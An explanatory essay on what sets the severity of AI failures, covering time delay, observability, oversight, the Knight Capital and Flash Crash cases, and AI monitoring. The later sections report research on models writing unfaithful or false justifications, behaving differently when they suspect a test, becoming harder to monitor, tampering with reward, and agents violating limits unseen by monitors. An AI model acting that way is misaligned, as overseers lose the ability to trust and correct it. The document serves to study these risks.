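# What determines how severe an AI system failure becomes: observability, oversight, coupling and damage potential

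## What severity means and which factors are thought to set it

The severity of an AI failure is the amount of harm it causes. Severity depends only partly on the mistake itself, since the same mistake can be harmless in a laboratory and disastrous in a factory. People who study accidents therefore also look at how quickly the AI's outputs take effect, what the operators can see, whether anyone is watching, and how much the system controls.

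In 2018, a program meant to play a video game for a high score began making seemingly random moves. The moves triggered a bug that sharply raised the score while the program made no further progress through the game. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) recount this episode and others in which programs exploited flaws in their simulators. They write that such a hack can be an amusing bug in an experiment, but a similar one in an autonomous vehicle or an industrial control system would be dangerous. As a hypothetical example, a plant controller rewarded for keeping a pressure reading within limits might find a way to hold the reading steady while the pressure rises. Unlike a game score, that reading affects safety because people and other machines in the plant act on it.

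### Failure, accident, target and severity

A failure occurs when an AI component does something its operators did not want, whether or not harm follows. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) uses a stricter definition from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, under which a system or component fails when it does not perform its expected function for a specified time under specified conditions. The paper also takes from her the distinction between a failure, which is an event, and an error, which is a standing condition that may lead to one. For example, a faulty line of code is an error that can remain in a program for years before it produces a failure.

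The stricter definition fits the video game badly because the program raised the score, as its designers had told it to. Williams and Yampolskiy argue more generally that a learner that hacks its environment is "simply doing what was specified". A definition based on what the operators wanted avoids this problem.

An accident is a failure that causes substantial harm to the wider system or to people. How much harm counts as substantial is a choice. Leveson's definition requires "at least" a specified level of loss, so an insurer and a safety regulator who set different levels could disagree about whether the same event was an accident. In their tables of AI failures, Scott and Yampolskiy use "accidental" to describe human intention rather than the amount of harm, and apply it to failures that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

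A target is anything the AI's output can affect, from a software signal to a valve, a database or a reader.

Severity is also distinct from likelihood. Risk, in the definitions of the EU AI Act (the European Union's law on artificial intelligence), means the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm; the wording comes from the European Commission's *Article 3* text. For a given kind of failure one can write this as

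expected harm = P(failure) × E(harm | failure),

where the second term, the average harm given that the failure has happened, is the severity. That term has chances of its own inside it. Suppose a payment system sends one wrong transfer in every thousand, each worth $10,000, and a clerk catches nine out of ten of the wrong ones before the money leaves. The clerk has done nothing to the failure rate, but the average loss per failure has dropped from $10,000 to $1,000. Anything that helps people catch a failure in time therefore bears on severity, even though it works by changing a probability.

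Assessors often multiply likelihood by severity and keep only the product. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual tool, a risk matrix, which scores each danger for likelihood and for severity, usually from 1 to 5. In its example, likelihood runs from under 1% to over 90%, and severity from a mild inconvenience to a death or a loss above $10 million. A near-certain inconvenience (5 × 1) and a very unlikely death (1 × 5) therefore get the same product, though they call for quite different remedies. The severity scale is also crude at the top, where one death and ten thousand deaths both score 5.

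### Describing how bad a failure was

A single number also leaves out what kind of harm occurred. Scott and Yampolskiy classify the consequences of AI failures as physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural, and by whether individuals, corporations or communities suffer them. A voice assistant that recorded a private conversation and sent it to a random contact did emotional harm to individuals. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which began producing racist messages within hours of its release on Twitter, did social harm to a community. In this scheme, only individuals can suffer physical, mental or emotional harm, but all three groups can suffer financial harm.

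The scheme's categories mark the level at which a failure acts, not how many people it hurts, so "individuals" may mean one person or all of humanity. Whether anyone can reverse the harm is also a separate matter. A wrong entry in a database with a good backup is a nuisance, but the harm can be permanent if the entry has already led a surgeon to operate. AI researchers have also built reversibility into tests. Williams and Yampolskiy cite the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated worlds in which one task is to get from one place to another without changing the surroundings irreversibly.

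Then there is the matter of who bears the harm. Williams and Yampolskiy take over four classes of victim from the organisation researchers Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia:

- First-party victims are the operators of the system.
- Second-party victims are its users and the staff who work around it without operating it.
- Third-party victims are unrelated bystanders.
- Fourth-party victims are people in future generations.

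The classes matter morally because bystanders and future people cannot avoid the danger and may not know that it exists. Williams and Yampolskiy treat harm to the first two classes, by contrast, as internal to the business. That is plausible for a factory, where the people near the machine work there, but much less plausible for a consumer product. A chatbot's users are also second parties, and there may be millions of them. None are on the payroll, and few have any idea how the chatbot works.

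Lawmakers cannot leave the level of harm open in this way, since a duty to report accidents needs a line. The EU AI Act draws one with its definition of a "serious incident", which the European Commission (2025) reproduces in draft guidance on reporting. The term covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious damage to someone's health
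- a disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of the duties in EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights
- serious damage to property or to the environment

The Act's definition uses some of the dimensions above. It separates the four outcomes by kind of harm. Reversibility counts only for infrastructure, so on a plain reading a long power cut from which the grid recovers completely could fall outside the second outcome, though a death during the cut would bring it under the first. The number of victims is not a criterion, and breaches of fundamental rights need not be "serious" to count. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague and that industry has complained about this. The draft guidance fills some of the gaps, and it sets a fairly low bar for serious harm to health.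 According to Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, the term covers any life-threatening illness, any impairment of the body, even a temporary one, a stay in hospital, and medical treatment to prevent one of these.

The EU AI Act's reporting deadlines do not follow the gravity of the harm. For the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. One likely reason for the short deadline for disruptions is that they may still be spreading when the report arrives, so an early warning can reduce the harm.

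Legal definitions of this sort should in time produce better records. For now, the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms are limited for most risks. Claims about what makes failures severe rest much more on accident theory and individual cases than on statistics.

### From output to harm

An AI's output can do harm only through some connection to the world, and Williams and Yampolskiy distinguish three kinds. The AI may inform a person who then decides, directly control the moving parts of a robot or a chemical plant, or act through an information system, as a social media bot does when it answers users in real time.

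In the chemical plant, the AI computes a value, a controller turns it into an electrical signal, and the signal moves a valve. The valve changes the flow of a fluid, which alters a reaction downstream. If the reaction goes wrong, the effects can spread to neighbouring equipment and then to people nearby.

People can intervene at several points in this chain. Before the signal leaves the computer, somebody can review it and approve or reject it, which is known as having a human in the loop. After the valve has moved, an operator who notices the flow rising can close the valve by hand. Once the reaction is running away, the staff can only limit the damage by shutting down the neighbouring units and clearing the building.

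The kind of connection determines which of these points exist. If the AI only advises, the person who decides is a checkpoint, though a poor one if that person accepts every recommendation. If the AI controls the valve directly, there is no checkpoint unless the designers add one. Bengio and colleagues likewise argue that failures of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, can do more harm than failures of a system that produces text for someone to read, because humans have fewer chances to intervene.

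### Rating the system before it fails

Williams and Yampolskiy, both at the University of Louisville, built their framework around this chain. It grew out of earlier schemes for classifying AI failures, including one by Scott and Yampolskiy that sorts failures by their consequences, the human intention behind them, how preventable they were, and the stage of development at which they were introduced. An analyst can apply most of that scheme only after a failure, but the 2021 framework is meant to be used beforehand. Williams and Yampolskiy rate the AI together with the system around it, and they look for the properties of systems that are close to an accident "instead of seeking a root cause".

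The root cause of a failure can be hard to pin down, as in the stock market "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell about 9% in a short time. Scott and Yampolskiy attribute the crash to trading algorithms that were badly prepared for large volumes of strategically placed trades, and they class those trades as malicious. Gipiškis and colleagues attribute it partly to the interaction of several algorithms, each working as intended. Scott and Yampolskiy concede that judgements about intention and preventability are partly subjective. But both accounts describe automated traders reacting to one another, which an analyst could have noted before the crash without deciding who was to blame.

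The framework's main factors, beyond the choice of target, are these:

- Time delay is the time between an AI's output and its significant effect on a target.
- Observability is how well operators can tell the state of the system from what it shows them.
- Human attention is how often and how closely people check the system when nothing seems wrong.
- Correctability is how easily operators can stop a failure and restore normal service once they have noticed it.
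- Maximum damage is the most harm that someone malicious could do with control of the AI component.
- Coupling is how strongly and quickly a change in one component affects others.
- Interactive complexity is how far components affect one another in ways that operators do not expect or cannot follow.
- Energy level is the amount of energy the system uses or produces, low in a household appliance and high in a nuclear power station.
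- Knowledge gap is the difference between how widely people use a technology and how well they understand it.

The first four together indicate whether people can intervene in time. Maximum damage sets a rough ceiling on the harm. Coupling and interactive complexity help estimate the danger of a system accident, in which several failures interact unexpectedly. Energy level and knowledge gap help estimate how much damage could occur and which of the four classes of victim it could reach. Separate ratings cover the AI's autonomy, the complexity of its goals, its potential to escape confinement, and how readily people mistake it for a human.

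Most of these ideas have a long history outside AI. Williams and Yampolskiy draw on sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 normal accident theory, on high reliability theory, and on the attempt by Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia to reconcile the two through an open systems view of accidents. The borrowed parts were made for assessing risk as a whole, and they do not always separate severity from likelihood. A mature technology, for instance, tends to have fewer and less catastrophic failures, so a narrow knowledge gap reduces both likelihood and severity. The framework had not been proven in practice when it was published, and Williams and Yampolskiy wrote that applications to real systems were still needed to show where it helps and where it does not.

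An analyst using Williams and Yampolskiy's framework first has to decide on the target, meaning what the AI controls. In a chemical plant, this could be the signal in the computer, the electrical output of the controller, the valve, the flow or the reaction, and no single choice is right. An analyst who considers only the signal will find a wrong number that a restart can clear. One who looks only at the reaction will see the explosion but may miss the moment when someone could have prevented it by turning the valve. Williams and Yampolskiy therefore rate damage, coupling, complexity, energy and knowledge gap for every target and advise choosing targets at widely different scales, though any target the analyst overlooks still goes unrated. They also repeat the ratings for different ways of drawing the line between the AI, the system and its environment, which they admit takes some intuition.

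Time delay is defined relative to a particular target, so it is odd that, unlike the ratings that are repeated, it is recorded only once for the whole system. In the plant, the signal changes almost at once, while the reaction may take minutes or hours to go wrong, and a single value cannot describe both delays.

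## The time between an AI's output and its effect

An operator who spots a bad valve setting in a chemical plant can phone a colleague to close the valve if the reaction takes an hour to go wrong, but not if it takes two seconds, however alert or well trained the staff are. Williams and Yampolskiy draw the same contrast between assembly lines and automated stock trading. On an assembly line, at least a few seconds pass between steps, so a worker can notice a problem and step in. An automated trading system can go from apparent normality to catastrophe before its operators realise anything is wrong.

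### When there is time to intervene

People can avert a harm only if they finish responding before it happens:

detection lag + time to decide + time to act < time delay

The detection lag is the time from the start of a failure until someone responsible notices it. That person then has to work out what is wrong, choose a remedy and carry it out. The time delay on the right starts with the AI's output, so both sides start at the same moment if that output is itself the failure.

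Suppose an AI opens a valve too far, so that a tank will overflow in ten minutes. An alarm sounds after three minutes, the operator takes four more to find out which valve is open, and walking over to close it takes another two. The valve is closed after nine minutes, before the tank overflows. If a stronger pump fills the tank in eight minutes, the same response comes a minute too late.

Sounding the alarm a minute earlier helps as much as shortening the walk by a minute, because only the total time matters. But if the tank fills in ninety seconds and the walk takes two minutes, even an instant alarm is too late. In practice all these times vary, so a longer delay between output and effect makes a successful intervention more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

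### What a minute is worth

The inequality models harm as a single event, like the overflow. Many failures do harm continuously, so even a late response limits the total. In those cases, the harm prevented by responding a minute sooner depends on how the harm grows.

If harm grows at a constant rate r, the total after t minutes is r × t. At $10,000 a minute, responding one minute sooner always saves $10,000. If the harm instead doubles every d minutes from a starting value H₀, the total is H₀ × 2^(t/d). The table compares the constant case with a failure that starts at $1,000 of harm and doubles every five minutes.

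| Response complete after | Constant rate: total harm | Saved by finishing a minute sooner | Doubling: total harm | Saved by finishing a minute sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $100,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 | about $500 |
| 30 minutes | $300,000 | $10,000 | $64,000 | about $8,300 |
| 60 minutes | $600,000 | $10,000 | $4,096,000 | about $530,000 |

In the doubling case, stopping the failure a minute sooner always prevents about 13% of the total damage, which is very little early on and a large amount later. At ten minutes the doubling failure looks like the less urgent of the two because it has done one twenty-fifth of the harm, so an operator who ranks problems by the damage so far would attend to the wrong one. Real failures eventually stop doubling, for example when a market runs out of buyers or a firm runs out of money.

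### Knight Capital

Two stock market failures illustrate these times. Both involved conventional trading algorithms that followed rules programmers had written, not AI that had learned from data. They are still relevant because the operators faced the same shortage of time.

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, made a software error that cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

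Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors that began that morning. The firm needed new code in its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them out to be filled. Staff installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. The missed server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and had not tested the function again.

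When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own.

The trades averaged roughly 1,500 a second, so nobody could have vetted them one by one. But they continued for 45 minutes, which is long enough for people to act, and senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building up. They could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account holding it collected positions from several sources. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and the router kept trading while staff looked for the cause. During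 the search, they removed the new code from the seven good servers, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

Knight had its best chance to fix the fault before the market opened, when doing so would have cost little. From about 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the opening, its systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, and it may well have lost money faster in the later minutes because of the botched repair.

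Williams and Yampolskiy recommend an oversight component or a monitoring protocol for any system that combines a very short delay with poor observability or attention, unless its effects are trivial. Knight had a monitoring tool, but it depended entirely on somebody watching it, did not display each account's limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account that collected the stray positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the positions grew evenly, they passed $2 million within the first second. At that speed, a monitor is of little use unless it can stop the system automatically.

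Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges. According to the SEC (2013), the case was its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### The Flash Crash and the five-second pause

One exchange had an automatic stop during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Share indices were already down more than 4% that day and then fell another 5–6% within minutes, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC.

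*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reproduces the regulators' account of how the crash began. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, and ignored price and time. Heavier trading therefore made it sell faster, even when the heavy trading was a sign of trouble. In about 13 minutes the E-Mini fell 5.1%, and the waiting orders to buy shrank to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

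At 2:45:28, just after the E-Mini had fallen 12.75 points in about half a second, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in it for five seconds. No human could have called the pause in time. Terrence Duffy, chairman of the company that owns the exchange, explained the mechanism to a US Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010). It guards against a chain reaction among stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. The software pauses the market when such a chain would move the E-Mini by more than a set amount, which was six index points at the time. During a pause, traders can still enter, change and cancel most kinds of order, but the exchange completes no trades.

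During the five seconds, selling pressure partly eased and more buyers came forward, according to the regulators' report, excerpted in Mother Jones (2010). Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-Mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. However, figures from the regulators' staff, reported by the futures industry association FIA, show that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal while the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before. The fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51 as prices rose, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

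Duffy credited the pause with helping the recovery, though he was not a neutral witness. His best evidence is that individual shares, which traded on exchanges without this kind of pause, kept falling for minutes afterwards. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, and between 2:40 and 3:00 investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. But a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had no such pause either, and by Duffy's own account it turned upward at about the same moment as the E-Mini. Traders who profit from price gaps between the two may have spread the recovery from the E-Mini to the fund, or the selling may have been running out anyway, and one pause is too little evidence to tell which.

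### Slow failures

A long time delay gives operators more time to step in. It is easy to confuse with detection lag, which uses up that time and, if it is long enough, lets the harm accumulate.

An AI system can act on its outputs quickly yet go unchecked for a long time. One of Williams and Yampolskiy's case studies is a robot vacuum cleaner, which moves within seconds of a navigation decision but may run for weeks without anyone paying it attention. If it swallows a small valuable item, the owner may not find out until much later. Williams and Yampolskiy suggest warning owners that this can happen, so that someone who misses a ring thinks of checking the dust bag. The warning doesn't slow the robot, but it gives the owner a better chance of finding the ring before emptying the bag.

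When a system makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, each decision has its own delay before it takes effect, but the failure as a whole has a single detection lag, which is the time until someone notices the pattern. Suppose a benefits office uses a program to review claims, and the program wrongly ends 20 claims a week, mostly from one ethnic group. Each payment stops 30 days after the decision, so a clerk who spots a mistake has weeks to cancel it. But each decision looks reasonable on its own, and the bias appears only when somebody compares the groups. If the office compares them once a year, the program can make 1,040 wrong decisions before anyone notices, and about 950 of them will already have stopped someone's payments. If the office compares them every four weeks, it finds at most 80 wrong decisions, the oldest made 28 days earlier, and has two days to cancel that one before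 the payments stop.

Williams and Yampolskiy's framework has no separate rating for detection lag, so an analyst has to infer it from observability and human attention. An analyst who looked only at time delay would rate the benefits program as far safer than Knight's router, even though people lost their payments because of the program.

### Adding delay on purpose

Designers can also lengthen the delay deliberately, for example with a holding period that gives somebody a chance to check each output. Williams and Yampolskiy suggest a similar measure for Microsoft's chatbot Tay, arguing that having a person approve each tweet would have kept its hate speech from the public. It surely would have, but it would also have delayed every harmless reply from a chatbot meant for light conversation.

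A holding period delays every output, including the correct ones, and the cost can sometimes be calculated. The clerk in the earlier payment example saves $9,000 per thousand transfers, or $9 per transfer. If checking delays every payment by a day, it is worthwhile only when the delay and the clerk's wages together cost less than $9 per transfer. That may be true of ordinary invoices, but probably not of house purchases that must complete the same day. Some systems, such as a car's automatic brakes, cannot do their job if their outputs are delayed at all.

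Another way is a staged release, in which a developer gives a new system to a few users or machines before the rest. If 1% of users receive it for a week and a failure shows up in that week, the developer can stop the release before it reaches the other 99%. Those users also wait a week for the improvement, which matters if the new version closes a security hole. A staged release works only if the failure appears during the trial and somebody notices it. Knight installed its software over several days without discovering the missed server, probably because the orders that triggered Power Peg did not arrive until 1 August. The biased benefits program would most likely pass a one-week trial too.

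Trading halts apply the delay only when something seems to be going wrong, so they don't affect trading on an ordinary day. Kirilenko and colleagues favour wider use of short halts, with a coordinated reopening after each one. They find that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not cause the Flash Crash but made it worse by taking the last available orders ahead of slower traders. A halt briefly removes that advantage and gives slower buyers time to enter the market.

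It is hard to know how long a halt should last or how easily it should trigger. An advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Very sensitive triggers can also do damage. WatersTechnology's *Revisiting Circuit Breakers After Black Monday* says a halt can make matters worse when a quick reaction would have solved the problem, and that it leaves the rest of the market without information.

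Halting activity in one place may also send it elsewhere. During the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some falling shares, and Duffy believed orders then moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers, where prices fell further. The SEC's chairman also said differences between the exchanges' rules had worsened the disruption, as Euromoney's *FX comment* reports.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes automatic circuit breakers for AI, modelled partly on market trading halts. They are meant for accidents in which AI systems interact too quickly for people to supervise them, and where disconnecting the systems should stop the problem. Gruetzemacher does not expect them to be enough against an AI that deliberately resists control, since it could adapt to the response.

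### How precisely to measure the delay

Williams and Yampolskiy ask analysts only for the order of magnitude of the time delay, such as minutes, hours or days. They do not explain why, but a possible reason is that analysts only need to know whether the delay is longer than the time people need to respond. Delays range from milliseconds to months, and most are far shorter or far longer than that. A human supervisor cannot react in time whether a trading program acts in 5 milliseconds or 50, and a clerk who needs an hour has plenty of time whether a payment stops in 20 days or 30. Before a failure, the analyst is also guessing how a reaction or a market will behave, so a more exact figure would often be spurious.

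An analyst needs measured timings rather than a rough figure when the delay is close to the response time or when harm keeps doubling. These timings could come from a drill in which staff respond to a simulated failure. The operator in the earlier example saved the tank that filled in ten minutes and lost the one that filled in eight, but a rough estimate would record both delays as "minutes". If harm doubles every five minutes, a response that takes 60 minutes allows 256 times as much harm as one that takes 20.

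## What operators can see

Operators cannot respond to a failure until they see some sign of it, so how long they take to detect it depends heavily on what the system shows them. Knight Capital's staff, for example, could see the firm's holdings growing but not which program was causing the growth.

Williams and Yampolskiy rate observability from 0, for a complete black box, to 5, for an AI whose relevant inner workings anyone can trivially understand. They define only the two ends of the scale, so two analysts could easily differ by a point or two on the same system. Their own scores don't always match their descriptions. They call the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, "only poorly observable", yet give it a 3. They give HAL-9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a 1 because the crew can only talk to it and it can deceive them. But they also call HAL a "completely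 black-box system", which should mean a 0 on their scale.

Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines and processes, gives the word a stricter meaning. A system is observable if someone who knows its equations can work out its internal state from its outputs over time. Take a tank with two variables, liquid L and heat H, and one gauge that reads L. Each minute the tank loses a tenth of its liquid while its heat rises by a tenth:

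L(t+1) = 0.9 × L(t)

H(t+1) = 1.1 × H(t)

If the tank starts with 10 units of liquid, the gauge reads 10, then 9, then 8.1, whether the heat started at 1 or at 5. The system is unobservable because the heat, which keeps growing, never affects the liquid. Taking more readings or using a more accurate gauge would not reveal the heat.

Now suppose a heat-sensitive valve lets in 0.1 units of liquid a minute for each unit of heat:

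L(t+1) = 0.9 × L(t) + 0.1 × H(t)

The second reading is now 9.1 if the heat started at 1, and 9.5 if it started at 5. An operator who knows the equation can calculate the starting heat from two readings, as (L(1) − 0.9 × L(0)) / 0.1, without a thermometer. But an error of 0.1 in the second reading shifts the estimate by a whole unit. An operator who doesn't know about the valve will notice only that the level is falling a little slowly.

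A neural network is fully observable in the control theorist's sense, which requires only that the information be available, because an engineer can record every number inside it as it runs. The same network would score near 0 on Williams and Yampolskiy's 0 to 5 scale, which measures whether a person can use that information, because nobody can make sense of billions of raw numbers.

### Actions, reasons and surroundings

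A single score also combines three things an operator may need to see: what the AI did, why it did it, and what state the surrounding system is now in. Williams and Yampolskiy observe that most Roomba owners cannot tell where the robot has been or where its software places it on the map. The robot's route shows what it did, and its internal map helps explain why. An owner who could see both would still not know the state of the surrounding system, such as whether there is a ring in the dust bag.

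Different tools help with each of these.

| Tool | What the AI did | Why it did it | State of the surrounding system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Commands and tool calls, in order | Little, unless they include the AI's written reasoning | Only what sensors reported |
| Agent identifiers | Which agent took an action | Nothing | Nothing |
| Anomaly alarms | Actions that depart from the usual pattern | Nothing | Unusual readings, where sensors exist |
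| Explanations | A summary that may leave things out | A stated reason that may be false | What the AI takes the state to be |
| Interpretability tools | Nothing directly | Evidence from the model's internal computations | What the model represents, rightly or wrongly |

A log entry that reads "close valve" shows that the AI sent the command, but confirming that the valve closed takes a sensor on the valve. Agent identifiers, labels attached to each agent's actions, matter most when several agents share an account.

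An alarm can detect an anomaly even when nobody understands its cause. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a tripwire that switches off an AI whose score is much higher than expected, on the assumption that it has tampered with its own reward. Such alarms depend on a sound definition of normal behavior. The benefits program in the earlier example was biased from the start, so an alarm that learned from the program's own history would treat the bias as normal.

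### When an instrument makes matters worse

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings. Williams and Yampolskiy, citing Perrow's account, write that the gauges added to the confusion instead of informing anyone. When two gauges disagree, at least one is wrong, but operators can't tell which from the readings alone, so they have to diagnose the instruments as well as the plant. A third gauge would let them go with the majority, provided the gauges don't all fail for the same reason.

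Unlike conflicting gauges, a plausible but false explanation gives operators no warning that something is wrong. Williams and Yampolskiy argue that an AI that reports only that it has malfunctioned is easier to fix than one that misleads.

Suppose a plant failure has four equally likely causes and each takes three minutes to check. An operator with no explanation finds the cause in 7.5 minutes on average and 12 at most. If an AI names the right cause nine times out of ten, an operator who checks that one first needs 3.6 minutes on average, and still 12 at most. But suppose the explanation is so convincing that, when it is wrong, the operator spends 20 minutes repairing the wrong part before checking the others. The average rises to 5.3 minutes, still less than with no explanation, but the longest response rises to 29. If harm keeps doubling until the operator finds the cause, the longer worst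 case matters more than the shorter average.

Williams and Yampolskiy think the danger is limited if explanations are accurate enough, if they can only be wrong within known bounds, or if the operator knows to second-guess them. An early experiment by Das and colleagues (2020), as they describe it, did fairly well on the first two conditions. A program translated the failures of a simulated household robot into plain sentences. It was right about 90% of the time, and its mistakes stayed within closely related categories. Inexperienced users became better at correcting the robot, especially when the sentence gave a reason, such as an object being out of the arm's reach. The researchers could check each sentence against a known failure in the simulation, which operators of a deployed system usually can't do.

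Williams and Yampolskiy also point to experiments on split-brain patients, whose brain hemispheres cannot share information normally. The left hemisphere confidently gave false reasons for actions the right had controlled. Williams and Yampolskiy conclude that people should be sceptical of plausible explanations from AI too.

### Whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful

Many language models now write out steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers typically have one AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and chain of thought, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute. The chain of thought only helps a monitor understand why the model acted if it reflects how the model reached its decision.

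*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the written steps. If the prompt's influence bypasses the steps, they are unfaithful, even if they look sensible. One test is to alter the steps and see whether the answer changes.

A more common test gives a model a hint about the answer to a question and checks whether the model mentions using it. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran this test on two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports. When the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. Both models are now old.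 *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a figure below 20% for models trained to reason, but also finds in the literature that these models are more faithful than models without that training.

These percentages probably make the reasoning look less faithful than it is. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them, according to Exame. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures.

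Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that answer "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X. In the paper's own experiments, a model was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* as one of the two every time. In its reasoning, the model attributed the choice to the show's fame, but the paper lists this as a case where the real cause is missing from the reasoning.

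*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares the reasoning models wrote when they gave opposite answers to the same question. These texts were 96% as similar as those from runs that ended in the same answer, and GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed significantly along with its answer. This suggests that the written reasoning often does not determine the answer. But a measure of overall similarity can miss a small change that matters, such as a "not" in the last line of an argument.

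How far an operator can trust a model's written reasoning seems to depend on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well, and that it can become "performative" once the model has settled on an answer. An operator therefore has more reason to rely on the written steps of a long, difficult job than on those of a quick decision. However, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that models sometimes write down a mistake in a multi-step maths problem and still reach the right result, so part of the calculation must have happened outside the text.

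Mikulik and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warned that chain-of-thought monitoring might be fragile and recommended using it alongside other methods. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) states that the model is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect monitorability to keep declining as OpenAI's models become more capable, though they base this on two indirect measures that they call imperfect. In December, AISI also reported that its own pre-release tests showed a weakening in several properties that make AI systems monitorable.

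Testers may also see different behavior from what operators see later. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. In an OpenAI study that Exame describes, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes from real use of Codex, the company's coding agent.

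### Which violations monitors can detect

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply the idea of observability from control theory to AI agents. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, and their preliminary paper gives only their own views. They describe an agent's risk with two or three numbers, such as how often a coding agent carries out destructive operations and how far its access reaches. These numbers normally fluctuate around a fixed level. When the agent starts to violate its limits, a steady push moves them in a direction that represents the kind of violation.

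Monitors take noisy readings at intervals. Some readings cover what the agent attempts, such as a drafted order or a requested deletion, before any safeguard blocks it. Others cover the state that results. Nagaraj and Lee separate the two because a safeguard that holds the state steady also hides the evidence that the agent is pushing against it. Every violation then falls into one of three classes:

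- **Visible in attempts.** The change appears at the next reading of the agent's attempts, whatever the safeguards are doing.
- **Visible only in the state.** The attempts look normal, but the effects gradually reach something that the monitors measure. Detection takes longer, and safeguards can mask the effects.
- **Unobservable.** The change never reaches either kind of reading. More monitors, more frequent readings and less noise make no difference.

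With only the level gauge, a disturbance to the heat in the first tank is unobservable. In the tank with the valve, the same disturbance is visible only in the state, because the heat changes immediately and the level changes afterward. Nagaraj and Lee simulated a similar two-variable system. When the violation was unobservable, the estimated probability that something was wrong stayed at its starting value of 50%.

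Suppose every monitor of a coding agent counts destructive operations, but none records what the operations act on. If the agent switches from damaging a scratch copy to damaging the main code at the same rate, the count does not change. Adding a monitor that records the targets would reveal the switch, while adding more counters would not. The readings of attempts come from logged actions rather than the model's written reasoning, so they remain useful even if that reasoning becomes harder to trust.

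Even a visible violation takes time to confirm, because a single odd reading may be noise. Nagaraj and Lee estimate the average wait as

detection delay = Δ × (½ + ln(1/α) / D),

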